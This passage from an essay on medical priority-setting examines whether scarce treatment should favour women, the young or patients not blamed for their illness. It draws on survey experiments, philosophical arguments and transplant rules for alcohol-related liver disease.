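The shipwrecks may differ from the surveys largely because the men on board had more to lose. Participants lost nothing by choosing the women's project in a questionnaire, and a few pounds by favouring women in the shock experiment. A man who gave up his place in a lifeboat could die. The shipwrecks therefore show that few people will take that risk, but they provide little evidence about how a hospital official would choose between two strangers at no personal risk.

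*Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters* reports that women also fare worse in floods, partly because of caring duties and their social and economic position. After the authorities ordered people to leave New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, women made up 80 per cent of those who remained. People with less money or with relatives to look after may find it harder to leave, so this figure need not mean that rescuers preferred men.

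Reluctance to harm women may have made their medical care worse. Graso and colleagues suggest that it helped keep women out of risky medical research, and that the research on men then produced treatments that work better for men than for women. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

### Defences of favouring women

A defence of favouring women has to justify it in the opening hospital case, where the 100 women and 100 men differ only in sex. Women's greater vulnerability cannot justify it there, because treatment does as much for the men as for the women. On a ship, if a woman is less likely than a man to survive without a place in the lifeboat, the place does more for her, and giving it to her can be impartial. But a rescuer who cares about vulnerability should also put a frail man ahead of a strong woman.

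People may also favour women because they imagine that the women have young children. Michailidou tested this by telling participants either that both patients had two children or that neither had any. Participants favoured women to a similar degree in both conditions, so assumptions about who has children probably explain little of the preference. If dependants should count, a service could ask patients about them directly, and would then put a single father ahead of a childless woman.

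Graso and Reynolds (2024), in *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, offer a related evolutionary explanation. A group of 20 women and four men can have far more children than one of 20 men and four women, so groups that protected women may have grown faster. They cite a study in which the preference for saving women disappeared when the people in danger were past middle age. Most of the experiments they review used Western samples, so it is unclear how widespread the preference is. Even if the explanation is correct, it does not give doctors a reason to favour women, because a modern country's survival does not depend on one more woman of childbearing age.

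Vulnerability, dependants and the ability to have children are at best reasons to favour people with those characteristics, so they do not justify favouring women when sex is the only difference.

Women's past disadvantage could be a reason to favour them, if compensation owed to women as a group can go to any woman. Some people seem to think this way. In the second experiment by Graso and colleagues, people with stronger egalitarian or feminist views more strongly preferred measures that benefited women at men's expense. In the third, feminist views made no reliable difference, so the wish to correct past injustice cannot be the whole explanation.

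The argument for compensation needs more than the fact that women have suffered injustice. The woman treated may have had an easy life, while the man who goes without may have had a hard one and wronged nobody. Women have often had less pay and power, but Graso and Reynolds point out that men die younger. Someone who wanted to even out years of life between the sexes would choose the men. A defender therefore has to explain why extra years of life for one woman make up for other women's lost pay or power, and why a male patient should go without treatment to provide them.

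The remaining possible explanation is social expectation. Michailidou's participants predicted that other people would favour women, though less than they did themselves, and Michailidou takes this as a hint that a norm exists. But participants also predicted that others would favour patients with high incomes, and then gave those patients less priority themselves, so people evidently do not always do what they expect others to do.

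An expectation can still justify a rule when people need to coordinate. A crew evacuating a ship needs an order of priority that everyone already knows, and even an arbitrary order may be better than a fight for the lifeboats. A hospital with one treatment and two patients doesn't need a rule like this, because it can draw lots.

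## Age: favouring the young

People are much more willing to say that the young should come first than that women should. In the Swedish matching task, 44 per cent valued children more than adults, while only about one in eight gave women and men different weights. People who favour the young can also point to differences that sex alone does not provide, since a cured child usually has more years ahead than a cured adult, and a child who dies has lived fewer.

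### Three reasons for putting the young first

In *Does moral reasoning influence public values for health care priority setting?*, Denburg, Ungar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three motives that could lead people to favour the young. People may want to produce as many years of healthy life as possible, which favours the young only because treatment usually gives them more years. They may want everyone to have a fair share of life, which favours those who have had least. Or they may value the stages of life in which people contribute most to others, which usually favours young adults.

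The argument from life-years starts with what patients want for themselves. *Queue questions*, an article on the ethics of COVID-19 vaccination, points out that people would care whether a treatment prolonged their own life very briefly or gave them many years. If the length of the extra life matters to each patient, a health service has a reason to count it too.

Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the idea of a fair share, or "fair innings", as the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as 70 years. On this view, anyone who dies earlier has lost out, and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". The principle compares whole lifetimes, so it ignores how ill people are now. Age is only a first approximation, because the quality of the years also counts. If illness has made each year of a 40-year-old's life half as good as a healthy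 one, that person has had the equivalent of 20 healthy years, the same as a healthy 20-year-old.

The fair innings principle gives the same improvement in health more weight when it goes to someone who has had less health so far, whereas Williams had earlier valued it equally whoever got it. He concluded that the principle requires more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone would.

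Suppose four patients, aged 5, 20, 40 and 75, all need the same treatment to avoid dying soon, and there is not enough for all of them. The table shows their order of priority under each reason in three cases. In the first, anyone treated will live to 85. In the second, the 20-year-old has another disease and would gain only five years. In the third, every patient would gain exactly five years. Fair innings here means that whoever has lived the fewest years comes first, and social value counts only the paid work and childcare that people typically do at the patient's age.

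| Reason | Everyone treated lives to 85 | The 20-year-old gains only five years | Everyone gains five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 5, 20, 40, 75 | 5, 40, 75, 20 | All equal |
| Fair innings | 5, 20, 40, 75 | 5, 20, 40, 75 | 5, 20, 40, 75 |
| Social value of the life stage | 40, 20, then 5 and 75 | 40, 20, then 5 and 75 | 40, 20, then 5 and 75 |

Counting life-years and applying fair innings lead to the same choice in the first case, but they differ on how many old people it would take to outweigh one young person. Treatment gives the 20-year-old 65 years and each 75-year-old ten, so counting life-years puts seven 75-year-olds ahead of one 20-year-old. If a fair innings is 70 years and people who have had it always come last, no number of 75-year-olds would outweigh the 20-year-old.

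The social value ranking depends on what counts as a contribution. Counting future work would move the 5-year-old up in the first two cases, because the child has a whole working life ahead. It would make no difference in the third case, where the child would die at ten.

### How many older lives people equate with one younger life

In a 1991 telephone survey, reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans to choose between saving younger and older people. Some respondents chose between a medical programme that would save 200 people aged 20 and an equally expensive one that would save some number of 60-year-olds. The interviewer then raised the number of 60-year-olds for respondents who had chosen the younger group and lowered it for the rest. For other respondents, the younger group was aged 30 or 40.

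For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving eight 60-year-olds (the article's abstract gives seven). Saving one 30-year-old was as good as saving eleven 60-year-olds, and saving one 40-year-old was as good as saving seven. If people had counted only life-years, the figures would have been about three for a 20-year-old and two for a 40-year-old. Life-years also cannot explain why a 30-year-old counted for more than a 20-year-old. The curve that Cropper and colleagues fitted to the answers peaked at 28. They suggest that people may care especially about saving those who are raising children.

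The exact ratios are uncertain. When there were three 60-year-olds for every 20-year-old, 86 per cent of people chose the young. The share fell to 56 per cent with five and 40 per cent with 30. Because it falls so slowly after five, a small change in people's answers would change the median a lot. The survey also asked people to choose between groups instead of giving the numbers they considered equivalent, and choosing tends to strengthen favouritism.

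Respondents' own age made no difference to their answers, which counts against self-interest as an explanation.

A newer survey found a weaker preference. Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, asked more than 14,000 people in 12 countries whether a life-saving vaccine should go to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years each. According to the researchers' summary, Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, about two thirds chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, people would give up about two and a half 75-year-olds to save one 55-year-old, slightly fewer than the three it would take to match the 55-year-old's remaining years. A strict fair innings rule set at 70 years would have put the figure above three, because the 75-year-olds have had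 their share and the 55-year-old has not.

Employment changed the answers considerably. Respondents valued one 55-year-old as much as just over two 75-year-olds when both patients had the same employment status. The figure rose above three when only the younger patient worked. Many respondents preferred to save the older patient when only that patient worked. A job does not change how long patients have lived or have left to live, so these respondents must have been thinking about something else, such as contribution or need.

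### When both patients gain five years

If people favoured the young only because the young gain more years, the preference would disappear once the gains were equal. Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important*, tested this with 2,098 Australians aged 16 and over. In each question, respondents compared two programmes that each gave 100 patients the same benefit, such as two or five more years of life. One programme was for patients aged between one month and 24 years, and the other was for patients aged 40 or 55. The researchers then varied the size of the preferred group to find roughly when respondents considered the two programmes equally good. They also let half of the respondents answer that they had no preference.

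Among the respondents who had that option, 45 per cent favoured the younger group when each patient would gain two years, 28 per cent favoured the older group and 27 per cent favoured neither. On average, they favoured the young only slightly. For a five-year gain, they counted one 10-year-old as 1.14 people aged 40, and most of their weights for school-age children were between 1 and 1.3. They gave less weight to one-month-old babies and two-year-olds than to adults. This is hard to reconcile with fair innings, which would put babies first, or at least level with 40-year-olds if everybody under 70 has the same claim.

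These weights are far below the ratio of seven or eight to one in the American survey. Much of that earlier preference for the young may therefore have been about the years of life a rescue would add, although the surveys also differed in country, decade and method. Peasgood and colleagues warn against applying their weights to life-saving treatments.

Even the small remaining preference may not be about age itself, because five years at one age can mean something different from five years at another. *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* reports interviews from the same project. In one, a 27-year-old man put 4-year-olds ahead of 40-year-olds because the children's extra years would include things like learning to tie their shoelaces. Other respondents favoured adults because they could use the time to put their affairs in order. Some did not want to prolong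 a small child's life if the parents would spend those years knowing that the child was about to die. In the online survey, 65 per cent of all respondents agreed that they had considered the effects of illness on children's future health, although the question had fixed the benefit in advance.

The gap between stated impartiality and revealed favouritism also appears with age. When Peasgood and colleagues asked about life-extending care in general, 55.1 per cent of all respondents said that priority should be the same regardless of age, 32.7 per cent would put children first and 12.2 per cent would put adults first. More than 46 per cent of the trade-off answers conflicted with the same person's general view. Some of these conflicts may be only apparent, since someone who favours teenagers over adults and adults over babies has no good way to say so in a question about "children".

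Respondents' age mattered in Australia, unlike in the American survey. Those aged 45 and over were about a third as likely as those under 25 to favour the younger patients. Parents of young children favoured the younger patients more than other respondents did.

Denburg and colleagues found that reflection weakens the preference for children. They asked 1,556 Canadians to divide priority between patients with an average age of 10 and patients with an average age of 40, in five medical scenarios. Before each answer, about half of the participants read a list of twelve ethical principles and picked the three that most influenced them. Participants who saw the list still favoured children, but less than the other participants did. The researchers had expected the list to strengthen the preference, because it included principles such as vulnerability and future potential. Participants most often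 picked treating people equally, relieving suffering and rescuing those at risk of dying.

### Why older children come before babies

The Australians' low weighting of babies fits an earlier finding in *Valuing different human lives* (Goodwin and Landy, 2014). Across several experiments, people put children ahead of adults, but often put older children ahead of younger ones. In Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Landy illustrated this with a doctor who has one dose of an antiviral drug and three patients, a 35-year-old, a 10-year-old and a baby. Most people would save the 10-year-old, and the most favoured ages were nine to twelve. The baby would come first under either the life-years or the fair innings principle.

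To find out why people favoured older children, Goodwin and Landy had participants think aloud while deciding. They mentioned that older children have had more invested in their lives, have more developed relationships and understand death better. In further experiments, the researchers varied each of these factors separately, and each affected how much people valued a life. In a statistical comparison of the explanations, relationships accounted for most of this preference.

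Relationships could matter for the child's own sake or for the sake of others. If a 10-year-old loses more by dying because friends and family already mean something to them, the preference reflects a difference in what the patients stand to lose. If relationships matter because others would grieve, a lonely 10-year-old should come after a popular one, which is much harder to defend. Neither version explains why children come before adults, since a 35-year-old may have as many close relationships as a 10-year-old. People must be combining relationships with something else, such as the years each patient has left.

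Surveys of poor households in Africa give mixed results on how much people value young children's lives. *High Level Results Summary* (2018), from the research organisation IDinsight, describes a pilot in which people often valued those aged 10 to 20 above younger children, and consistently valued adults over 40 least. IDinsight then surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya for the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that respondents placed more value on preventing deaths under the age of five, relative to later deaths, than GiveWell had assumed. IDinsight notes that many respondents referred to what a person could still achieve over a lifetime, a reason that favours the very young.

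### How the preference develops in childhood

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who would you save?*, asked 253 American children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, to make life-or-death choices between two people who differed in age and sex. Mendoza (2023), in *Transmission of the Valuations of Human Lives Between Mother and Child*, describes a similar task from an earlier study under one of the same researchers. The child is the captain of a sinking ship whose passengers cannot swim, and must choose which of two passengers to save or, in another version, which to give up. The passengers range from babies to old people.

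In the study by Cao and colleagues, older children chose the younger person more often than 5-year-olds did and favoured their own sex less. The researchers suggest that children gradually learn that old people have less time left. That would fit a growing concern for life-years, although the study compared different children at each age rather than following the same children over time.

Cao and colleagues conclude that even the youngest children did not value all lives equally. A choice between two people cannot show this, because a child who values both equally still has to pick one. For example, the mothers favoured younger people and females, and their preference for females was strongest when both people were the same age. They would have answered this way if many of them had chosen by age when the ages differed and used sex only to break ties.

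### The objection that age priority denies equal worth

Harris and Chappell disagreed over whether a longer future gives a patient a stronger claim. Their dispute returned during the pandemic, when a group of ethicists proposed distributing vaccines partly by the years of life they would save. In *Combatting Covid-19*, Harris (2020) argued that this fails to show equal concern for persons. His argument runs roughly as follows.

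1. Everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that will be.
2. A person who dies for lack of treatment loses everything they would ever have had, whether they are 17 or 70.
3. Everyone who dies against their wishes, when treatment could have saved them, therefore suffers the same injustice.
4. A service that puts the young first treats some of these losses as less important, and so does not count each person as one.

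Harris adds that murder is equally wrong whatever the victim's age. There is no agreed number of years that makes up a fair innings, and Harris considers any unwanted death premature if treatment could have postponed it.

The uncertainty in the first step of Harris's argument is not enough to support his conclusion. Nobody knows when a particular 17-year-old will die, but the 17-year-old can still expect many more years than the 70-year-old. A person can also believe that both have the same right not to be killed without believing that they have equal claims to the last ventilator. Goodwin and Landy found that people tend to see individuals as more equal in their right not to be harmed than in their right to be saved, though not completely equal in either.

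The complaint about the missing number applies to a cut-off at 70, but not to a rule that puts whoever has lived fewer years first. The difficulty with that rule is that it would put a patient of 39 before one of 40. A defender could answer that small differences should not count, and could draw lots between patients of similar age.

Harris does not object to every rule that mentions age. In the same article, he puts people over 65 near the front of the queue for a COVID-19 vaccine because the disease is more likely to kill them. With ventilators, a rule based on age can favour the young instead. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* compared several rules in a computer simulation, and the one based on age saved both the most lives and the most life-years. Someone who thinks that every life counts the same, however long, could accept that rule as a way to save more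 people.

### The reply that everyone passes through every age

Defenders of age priority answer that age is unlike sex because it changes. A rule that puts women first disadvantages men throughout their lives. Under a lasting rule that puts the young first, the same person has priority at 20 and gives way at 75. The rule treats two people who live equally long the same over their lifetimes, even though it treats them differently on any given day. Williams's fair innings argument also considers fairness over a whole lifetime. Putting the young first also fits what many people would want for themselves, since someone who could have guaranteed treatment at only one age would probably choose 20, when it would give them the chance to reach 75.

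A rule can treat people alike over a lifetime and still be unfair. If a hospital refused pain relief to everyone over 60, it would treat alike all those who live long enough, but the rule would be cruel. So the reply can answer the charge of discrimination, but the case for helping the young needs a separate reason, such as life-years or fair innings.

The reply also depends on the rule staying in force for a lifetime. If a country adopts it today, people who are now 75 will give way to the young without ever having had priority themselves. They also never had priority for treatments that did not exist when they were young. They have still lived longer than a patient of 20, which matters for fair innings.

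People who will not reach old age raise a different problem, because their priority depends on the reason for favouring the young. Suppose a 20-year-old has an inherited disease that will kill her at 30, whatever doctors do. If she and a healthy 40-year-old both need treatment for something else, she stands to gain 10 years and the 40-year-old about 45. A service that maximises life-years will put her second. Telling her that everyone is young once would not comfort her, because she is young now and has lost to someone twice her age. Fair innings would put her first, since she has had fewer years and will have fewer in total.

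If the youngest always come first, people who die early have no complaint about missing their turn, because they had priority at every age they reached. But many survey respondents would put a 10-year-old before a baby, and Cropper's respondents valued people in their late twenties most. A baby who dies because a 10-year-old came first will never reach the favoured age, so this argument cannot justify putting the 10-year-old first.

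## Innocence: favouring patients not blamed for their illness

Patients don't choose their sex or age, but they can do things that make them ill, and many people think this should count against them. In the matching experiments, fewer than half the participants gave equal weight to patients with healthy and unhealthy habits.

Patients are innocent in the sense used here if they are not seen as responsible for their own illness. Their conduct in other matters is irrelevant, so a burglar with an inherited kidney disease is innocent. Innocence is also separate from prognosis, since a former drinker who is blamed for their liver disease may still do well with a transplant.

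### Habits, character and prognosis in one vignette

Psychologists often group different kinds of innocence together. In *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making*, the "innocence effect" covers favouring people who did not cause their own illness, people without a criminal record and people who try to help themselves. The review suggests that the motives differ. People may be less willing to help smokers with cancer because they expect treatment to achieve little, and less willing to help child molesters with cancer because they think child molesters deserve to suffer.

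A single vignette can give participants several reasons to favour the same patients. Erlandsson and colleagues gave patients who smoked, drank and ate badly the same chance of survival as patients with healthy habits. A participant who chose the healthier group may have blamed the others for their disease or thought them irresponsible in general. The participant may also have expected them to die sooner of something else, because the stated chance of survival covered only the one disease.

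Researchers could isolate the effect of blame by comparing two smokers with the same life expectancy, one whose smoking caused the disease and one who inherited it. Disapproval of smoking would apply to both, so a preference for the second smoker would have to be based on the cause of the illness.

### Control, anger and help

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory explains why the cause of an illness might matter. People who see someone in need look for the cause. If they think the person could have controlled it, they hold them responsible, feel angry and become less willing to help, whereas if they think it was beyond the person's control, they feel sympathy and become more willing. On this account, a smoker with lung cancer will get less help than someone whose employer exposed them to asbestos without their knowledge, even if both are equally ill.

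Some of the research in *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* fits this account. People were more willing to donate when a charity's advertisement showed a blameless person than when it showed someone harmed by their own smoking or drunk driving. In another study, people reported less compassion for those they did not see as innocent and showed less activity in brain areas associated with emotion. These results support the theory's claims about sympathy better than its claims about anger. Drunk driving also endangers others, so some of the reluctance to donate may have been a reaction to wrongdoing.

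### Smokers, drinkers and scarce organs

Adrian Furnham has run a series of studies on who should get kidney treatment. *Patient characteristics and the allocation of scarce medical resources* (Furnham, Thomas and Petrides, 2002) describes the usual method. Participants read that a hospital has one free place on a kidney machine, and rank 16 patients who differ in four ways. As in a forced choice, they cannot give two patients equal priority. In earlier studies in the series, participants ranked non-smokers above smokers and non-drinkers above drinkers.

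A later study, *Prioritizing Patients for Surgery* (Furnham, Petrides and Callahan, 2011), used ratings, which allow ties. In it, 114 people in England rated 16 women from 1 (very low priority) to 7 (absolutely crucial), separately for a kidney transplant, fertility treatment and cosmetic surgery on the nose. The women differed in smoking, income, marital status and history of mental illness, and all met the medical requirements.

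| Treatment | Average priority for non-smokers | Average priority for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplant | 4.04 | 3.31 |
| Fertility treatment | 3.21 | 2.62 |
| Nose surgery | 3.32 | 2.84 |

The gap between smokers and non-smokers was about two thirds as large for nose surgery as for kidneys. Smoking does not cause a misshapen nose, so blame for the condition cannot explain all of the gap. Participants may have disapproved of smokers in general, or expected them to heal less well. People who had smoked also favoured non-smokers, though less strongly. Believing that people get what they deserve made no reliable difference to how participants rated smokers, although the researchers had expected those who believed this to be harsher.

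In *Allocation of transplantable organs*, Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001) directly examined whether people want to punish patients for causing their illness. They gave prospective jurors four scenarios, each of which involved dividing 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. One group had a history of drinking or smoking that worsened its prognosis, and in some scenarios this behaviour had also caused the organ failure. On average, the jurors gave that group 33 organs rather than an equal share of 50. They gave it significantly fewer when the behaviour had caused the disease than when it had only worsened the prognosis. Whether the behaviour was drinking or smoking made no significant difference. Jurors who had never smoked were the harshest.

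In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* (1999), 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia divided hearts between patients with and without a history of smoking, injecting drugs or eating fatty food against medical advice. Unlike in the later study, whether the behaviour had caused the heart failure did not affect their decisions. The difference may be due to the studies' designs. Each Philadelphia juror saw only one of five versions of the questionnaire, while jurors in the later study answered several scenarios and could notice that the cause had changed.

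### How much prognosis explains

The Philadelphia jurors gave fewer hearts to patients who were less likely to benefit. But they also gave fewer hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people with fatty diets, even when the drug users had better prospects. The researchers concluded that many people think such patients are simply less worthy. In the 2001 study, the group with unhealthy habits always had the worse prognosis, so the figure of 33 organs combines the effects of prognosis and perceived worthiness. Prognosis cannot explain the additional effect of having caused the disease if the jurors accepted the prognosis they read.

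People also disfavour some patients who are not blamed for their illness. In the ranking study by Furnham and colleagues, 130 British adults gave kidney patients without a history of mental illness an average rank of 6 out of 16, and those with one an average rank of 11. Participants may have expected patients with a history of mental illness to live less long or contribute less. Still, the result suggests that stigma can lower a patient's priority even when the patient is not blamed for the kidney disease.

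Doctors show a similar preference. Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 428 doctors in Britain and 1,141 in Norway for *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*. In one case, two patients in their forties needed the same liver, one because of a disease unrelated to drinking and the other because of alcoholic cirrhosis, though this patient had been sober for a year. In another, a doctor could rush to only one of two women who were bleeding heavily, one injured by a saw and the other by self-harm. In the last case, the two patients who needed a lung transplant were a current smoker in otherwise good health and a non-smoker in poor health who had recently had heart surgery.

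| Case | Country | Patient seen as less responsible | Patient seen as more responsible | Toss a coin | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Britain | 36.7% | 4.2% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Liver | Norway | 50.5% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 24.5% |
| Bleeding | Britain | 66.1% | 2.8% | 13.8% | 17.1% |
| Bleeding | Norway | 71.7% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| Lung | Britain | 54.4% | 25.2% | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Lung | Norway | 47.4% | 19.7% | 6.2% | 26.2% |

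More than half of the British doctors picked neither liver patient, but nine in ten of those who picked one chose the patient who had not been a drinker. The smoker with emphysema got more support, probably because he was otherwise healthier. Prognosis therefore seems to matter to doctors, but not enough to reverse the preference for blameless patients. It could still explain some of that preference, since doctors may have expected the drinker to relapse, the woman to harm herself again and the smoker to damage his new lungs. The British figures are less reliable than the Norwegian ones because only 6 per cent of invited British doctors agreed to take part.

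*Alcohol Consumption After Listing for Liver Transplantation* reports that patients who receive a liver because of alcohol-related disease survive five years as often as other recipients, though heavy drinking after the transplant may reduce survival at ten years. According to *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation*, up to 30 per cent return to harmful drinking, and over a third of those develop cirrhosis again, which is roughly one recipient in ten. These figures cover only patients accepted for a transplant, after transplant teams had turned away the candidates they thought most likely to relapse. Given these figures, someone who cares only about results has little reason to put an accepted candidate behind other patients.

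### The argument from responsibility

If prognosis does not justify the preference, its defenders need to show that responsibility for an illness weakens a patient's claim to treatment.

1. It is fair for people to bear the costs of choices they make freely and with knowledge of the risks.
2. This patient's illness came from such a choice.
3. Lower priority for treatment is a fair way to make the patient bear the cost.
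4. The patient therefore has a weaker claim than someone who fell ill through bad luck.

Addiction casts doubt on whether patients freely chose the behaviour that made them ill. Hu and Primc (2023), in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker*, note that alcohol dependence can impair control over drinking, and that most writers now hold such patients only partly responsible. The ethicist Walter Glannon thinks patients are responsible only if they were not coerced, could control themselves and knew the consequences, including the effect on their chance of a transplant. Another ethicist, Robert Veatch, objects that denying drinkers any responsibility would make all ethics impossible. His argument shows at most that drinkers keep some responsibility, and a hospital would need to know how much.

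Upbringing makes blame harder to judge. The smoker in the survey of doctors grew up on a farm where his whole family smoked. He may have started before he could weigh the risk, and was probably addicted by the time he could. Someone else might have started at 30 after reading the warnings. Medical records that list both only as smokers would not show this difference.

Genes affect both who drinks heavily and who falls ill from it. *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) puts the heritability of alcohol use disorder at about 50 per cent, meaning that genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people. This figure doesn't measure how far genes determine any one person's choices, so Glannon can still say that no gene forces a person to take the first drink. The role of luck in falling ill is harder to dismiss.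 Only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, and several known gene variants raise or lower the risk. If the choice to drink deserves a penalty, people who drink equally heavily deserve the same one, but a hospital can impose it only on those unlucky enough to need a liver.

Some writers set aside how the addiction began and blame patients for not seeking treatment. However, Mega and colleagues cite records of 799 people in the United Kingdom who died of alcohol-related liver disease. More than half had no diagnosis of the disease, or got one less than six months before they died, although the median patient had been in hospital five times in the previous five years. These people may have known they drank too much, but many had little chance to act on a warning about their liver.

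If freely choosing a risk weakens a patient's claim to treatment, it should weaken an injured climber's claim more than most alcoholics' claims, because climbers usually know the danger and few are addicted to climbing. Yet most of the doctors surveyed by Everett and colleagues would not give people lower priority for injuries or disease from high-risk sports, while most would for smoking, heavy drinking and drug abuse. Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors may see a more certain and direct link between these habits and ill health. But a fall from a cliff causes a broken back more directly than drinking causes cirrhosis. Someone who would treat the climber equally but not the drinker must be relying on something other than free choice, such as disapproval of drinking.

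A firefighter who develops lung disease from smoke also chose a dangerous activity, but hardly anyone would want to put the firefighter last for treatment. Neuroscience News reports that people in a Texas A&M University study favoured transplant candidates whose illness came from their work or their genes, and consistently put those with alcohol use disorder last. A defender of the argument could exempt risks that people take to benefit others. The hospital would then be judging how useful a patient's choices were to society, which is different from judging whether the patient made them freely. It would also have to decide how to rank a bartender or a professional boxer.

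Even patients who are fully responsible for their illness could be asked to contribute money instead of losing their place in the queue. A tax on alcohol makes everyone who takes the risk contribute, whether or not they fall ill, and someone who has paid it for decades can say they have already paid their share. Patients could also pay part of the bill for their treatment. Only 20 per cent of the British doctors and 9 per cent of the Norwegian ones supported such payments, while 44 per cent of the British and 52 per cent of the Norwegians thought access to scarce organs should depend on responsibility. It seems odd to reject a charge as too harsh but accept a greater risk of death. The doctors may have reasoned that some patients must go without when organs are scarce, whereas a health service does not have to charge.

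### Luck egalitarianism and its critics

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not through their own free choices. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes how this applies to medicine: patients who are ill by chance would get priority over those whose choices contributed to their illness. The view is attractive when two patients need the same liver and only one of them drank. If the patient who never drank doesn't get it, they die partly because the other's drinking added to the demand for livers.

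The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism is too harsh, because it would give a careless, uninsured driver no claim of justice to medical care after a crash. The objection is strong when a hospital has enough beds for everyone, since saving the driver would take little from others. It is weaker when two patients need the only available liver, because one of them will go without it no matter what the hospital does. A luck egalitarian can therefore treat every crash victim out of compassion and still consider responsibility when choosing who gets the liver.

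Luck egalitarians also have their own reason to be lenient towards drinkers. Genes, childhood and mental illness are matters of luck, so a consistent luck egalitarian must discount their influence on drinking before penalising anyone for it. For many patients with alcohol-related disease, it is unclear how much responsibility would remain.

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* presents the broader objection that excluding people for unhealthy behaviour is incompatible with equal moral worth. This goes too far as a general claim, because someone can think that two patients matter equally but that one has weakened their own claim to a particular organ, just as two equally worthy creditors can be owed different amounts. The objection does apply to people who, like many of the jurors in Philadelphia, seem to regard some patients as less worthy whatever the cause of their illness.

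### Responsibility as a tie-break

Some defenders would count responsibility only when two patients are equally urgent and equally likely to benefit. This turns a tie-break preference into a rule, so it would never reduce the number of lives saved. Veatch has also proposed subtracting a point or two from a drinker's urgency score, which runs from 6 to 40. That would be a mild trade-off preference, because a drinker could then rank below someone slightly less ill.

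Hu and Primc argue that a tie-break rule still has most of the problems it was meant to avoid. The hospital must decide who is responsible for their illness, and the other patient may not be innocent, since obesity can contribute to fatty liver disease and smoking to liver cancer. Patients might also hide their drinking from doctors who could hold it against them. The rule does not reduce the total number of lives saved, but the patient who loses the tie may still die.

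The case for considering blame is stronger when someone needs a second liver transplant because they kept drinking after the first. The philosopher Daniel Brudney points out that such a patient should know how scarce livers are and what drinking does to them. Even if the patient is not to blame, fairness may favour someone still waiting for their first transplant. Addiction can also limit a patient's control over their drinking, even when they know the consequences. To break ordinary ties between patients, Hu and Primc prefer waiting time, which is easy to measure but disadvantages people whose disease progresses too fast for them to wait.

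### Alcohol and liver transplants today

Official rules mostly reject blame as a criterion for allocating care. The American Medical Association, in *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), tells doctors not to base allocation on social worth or on a patient's contribution to their illness, but allows them to consider urgency and the likelihood and duration of benefit. Drinkers are a sizeable group of patients. In the United States, alcohol-related disease accounted for 41.1 per cent of adult liver transplant recipients, according to 2023 data cited in *Clinical outcomes of early versus standard liver transplantation*.

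Many transplant centres have required patients to go six months without alcohol before joining the waiting list. Some livers recover once the patient stops drinking, so the wait has a medical purpose, though it can also look like a punishment. Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues (2026) report in *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* that between 2 and 16 per cent of candidates with alcohol-related disease improve enough to leave the list. However, six months of abstinence has limited value by itself as a test of who will drink harmfully after a transplant.

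The six-month abstinence rule is hardest on patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, an acute inflammation of the liver that kills about 38 per cent of them within six months. In one American study of 147 patients who received a liver without a long period of abstinence, 94 per cent were alive after one year and 84 per cent after three. Ferrarese and colleagues warn against applying these results to everyone with the disease because the centres chose their patients very carefully. Germany still generally requires six months of abstinence for alcohol-related cirrhosis but allows exceptions in acute cases. One American centre, described in *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post‐Transplant Alcohol Relapse*, also accepts three months of abstinence combined with three months of addiction treatment, and makes exceptions for urgent patients with a low risk of relapse.

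In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) requires candidates to have a better than even chance of surviving for five years. Under NHSBT's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), specialists judge whether a patient is likely to return to harmful drinking, and no fixed period of abstinence is required. The document takes the same forward-looking approach to paracetamol overdoses, excluding a patient only if there is good reason to expect them to return to behaviour that would destroy the new liver or to have a quality of life they would find unacceptable.

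The policy still lists alcoholic hepatitis as an absolute bar to a transplant, but an appendix sets up a pilot programme for selected patients with the severe form. In *Liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis*, the British Liver Trust says these patients were excluded mainly because they had not had a chance to find out whether their liver would heal without alcohol, and partly because of fears that they would relapse. The pilot excludes anyone previously admitted to hospital for alcohol-related liver disease. That rule is consistent with the idea that people are more responsible for their illness once they have been warned, although NHSBT classes it as a medical criterion.

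Prognosis alone does not easily explain the British rule that patients who drink while on the transplant waiting list lose their place permanently. NHSBT acknowledges that most people who drink after a transplant come to no harm, though it could reply that drinking while waiting for one is a particularly bad sign. The rule also resembles a penalty for breaking an agreement, since patients learn of it when they join the list. Among doctors, 61 per cent in Britain and 47 per cent in Norway would give lower priority to patients who break a contract to change their lifestyle.

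Blame may have more influence before a patient reaches the transplant list. Mega and colleagues argue that stigma matters most when people decide whether to seek help and when doctors decide whom to refer. *Missed Diagnosis in Alcohol‐Related Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that doctors referred only 21 per cent of eligible patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis to a transplant centre. The figure does not show how many of the others were not referred because a doctor blamed them, but a rule requiring transplant centres to ignore blame could not help any of them.

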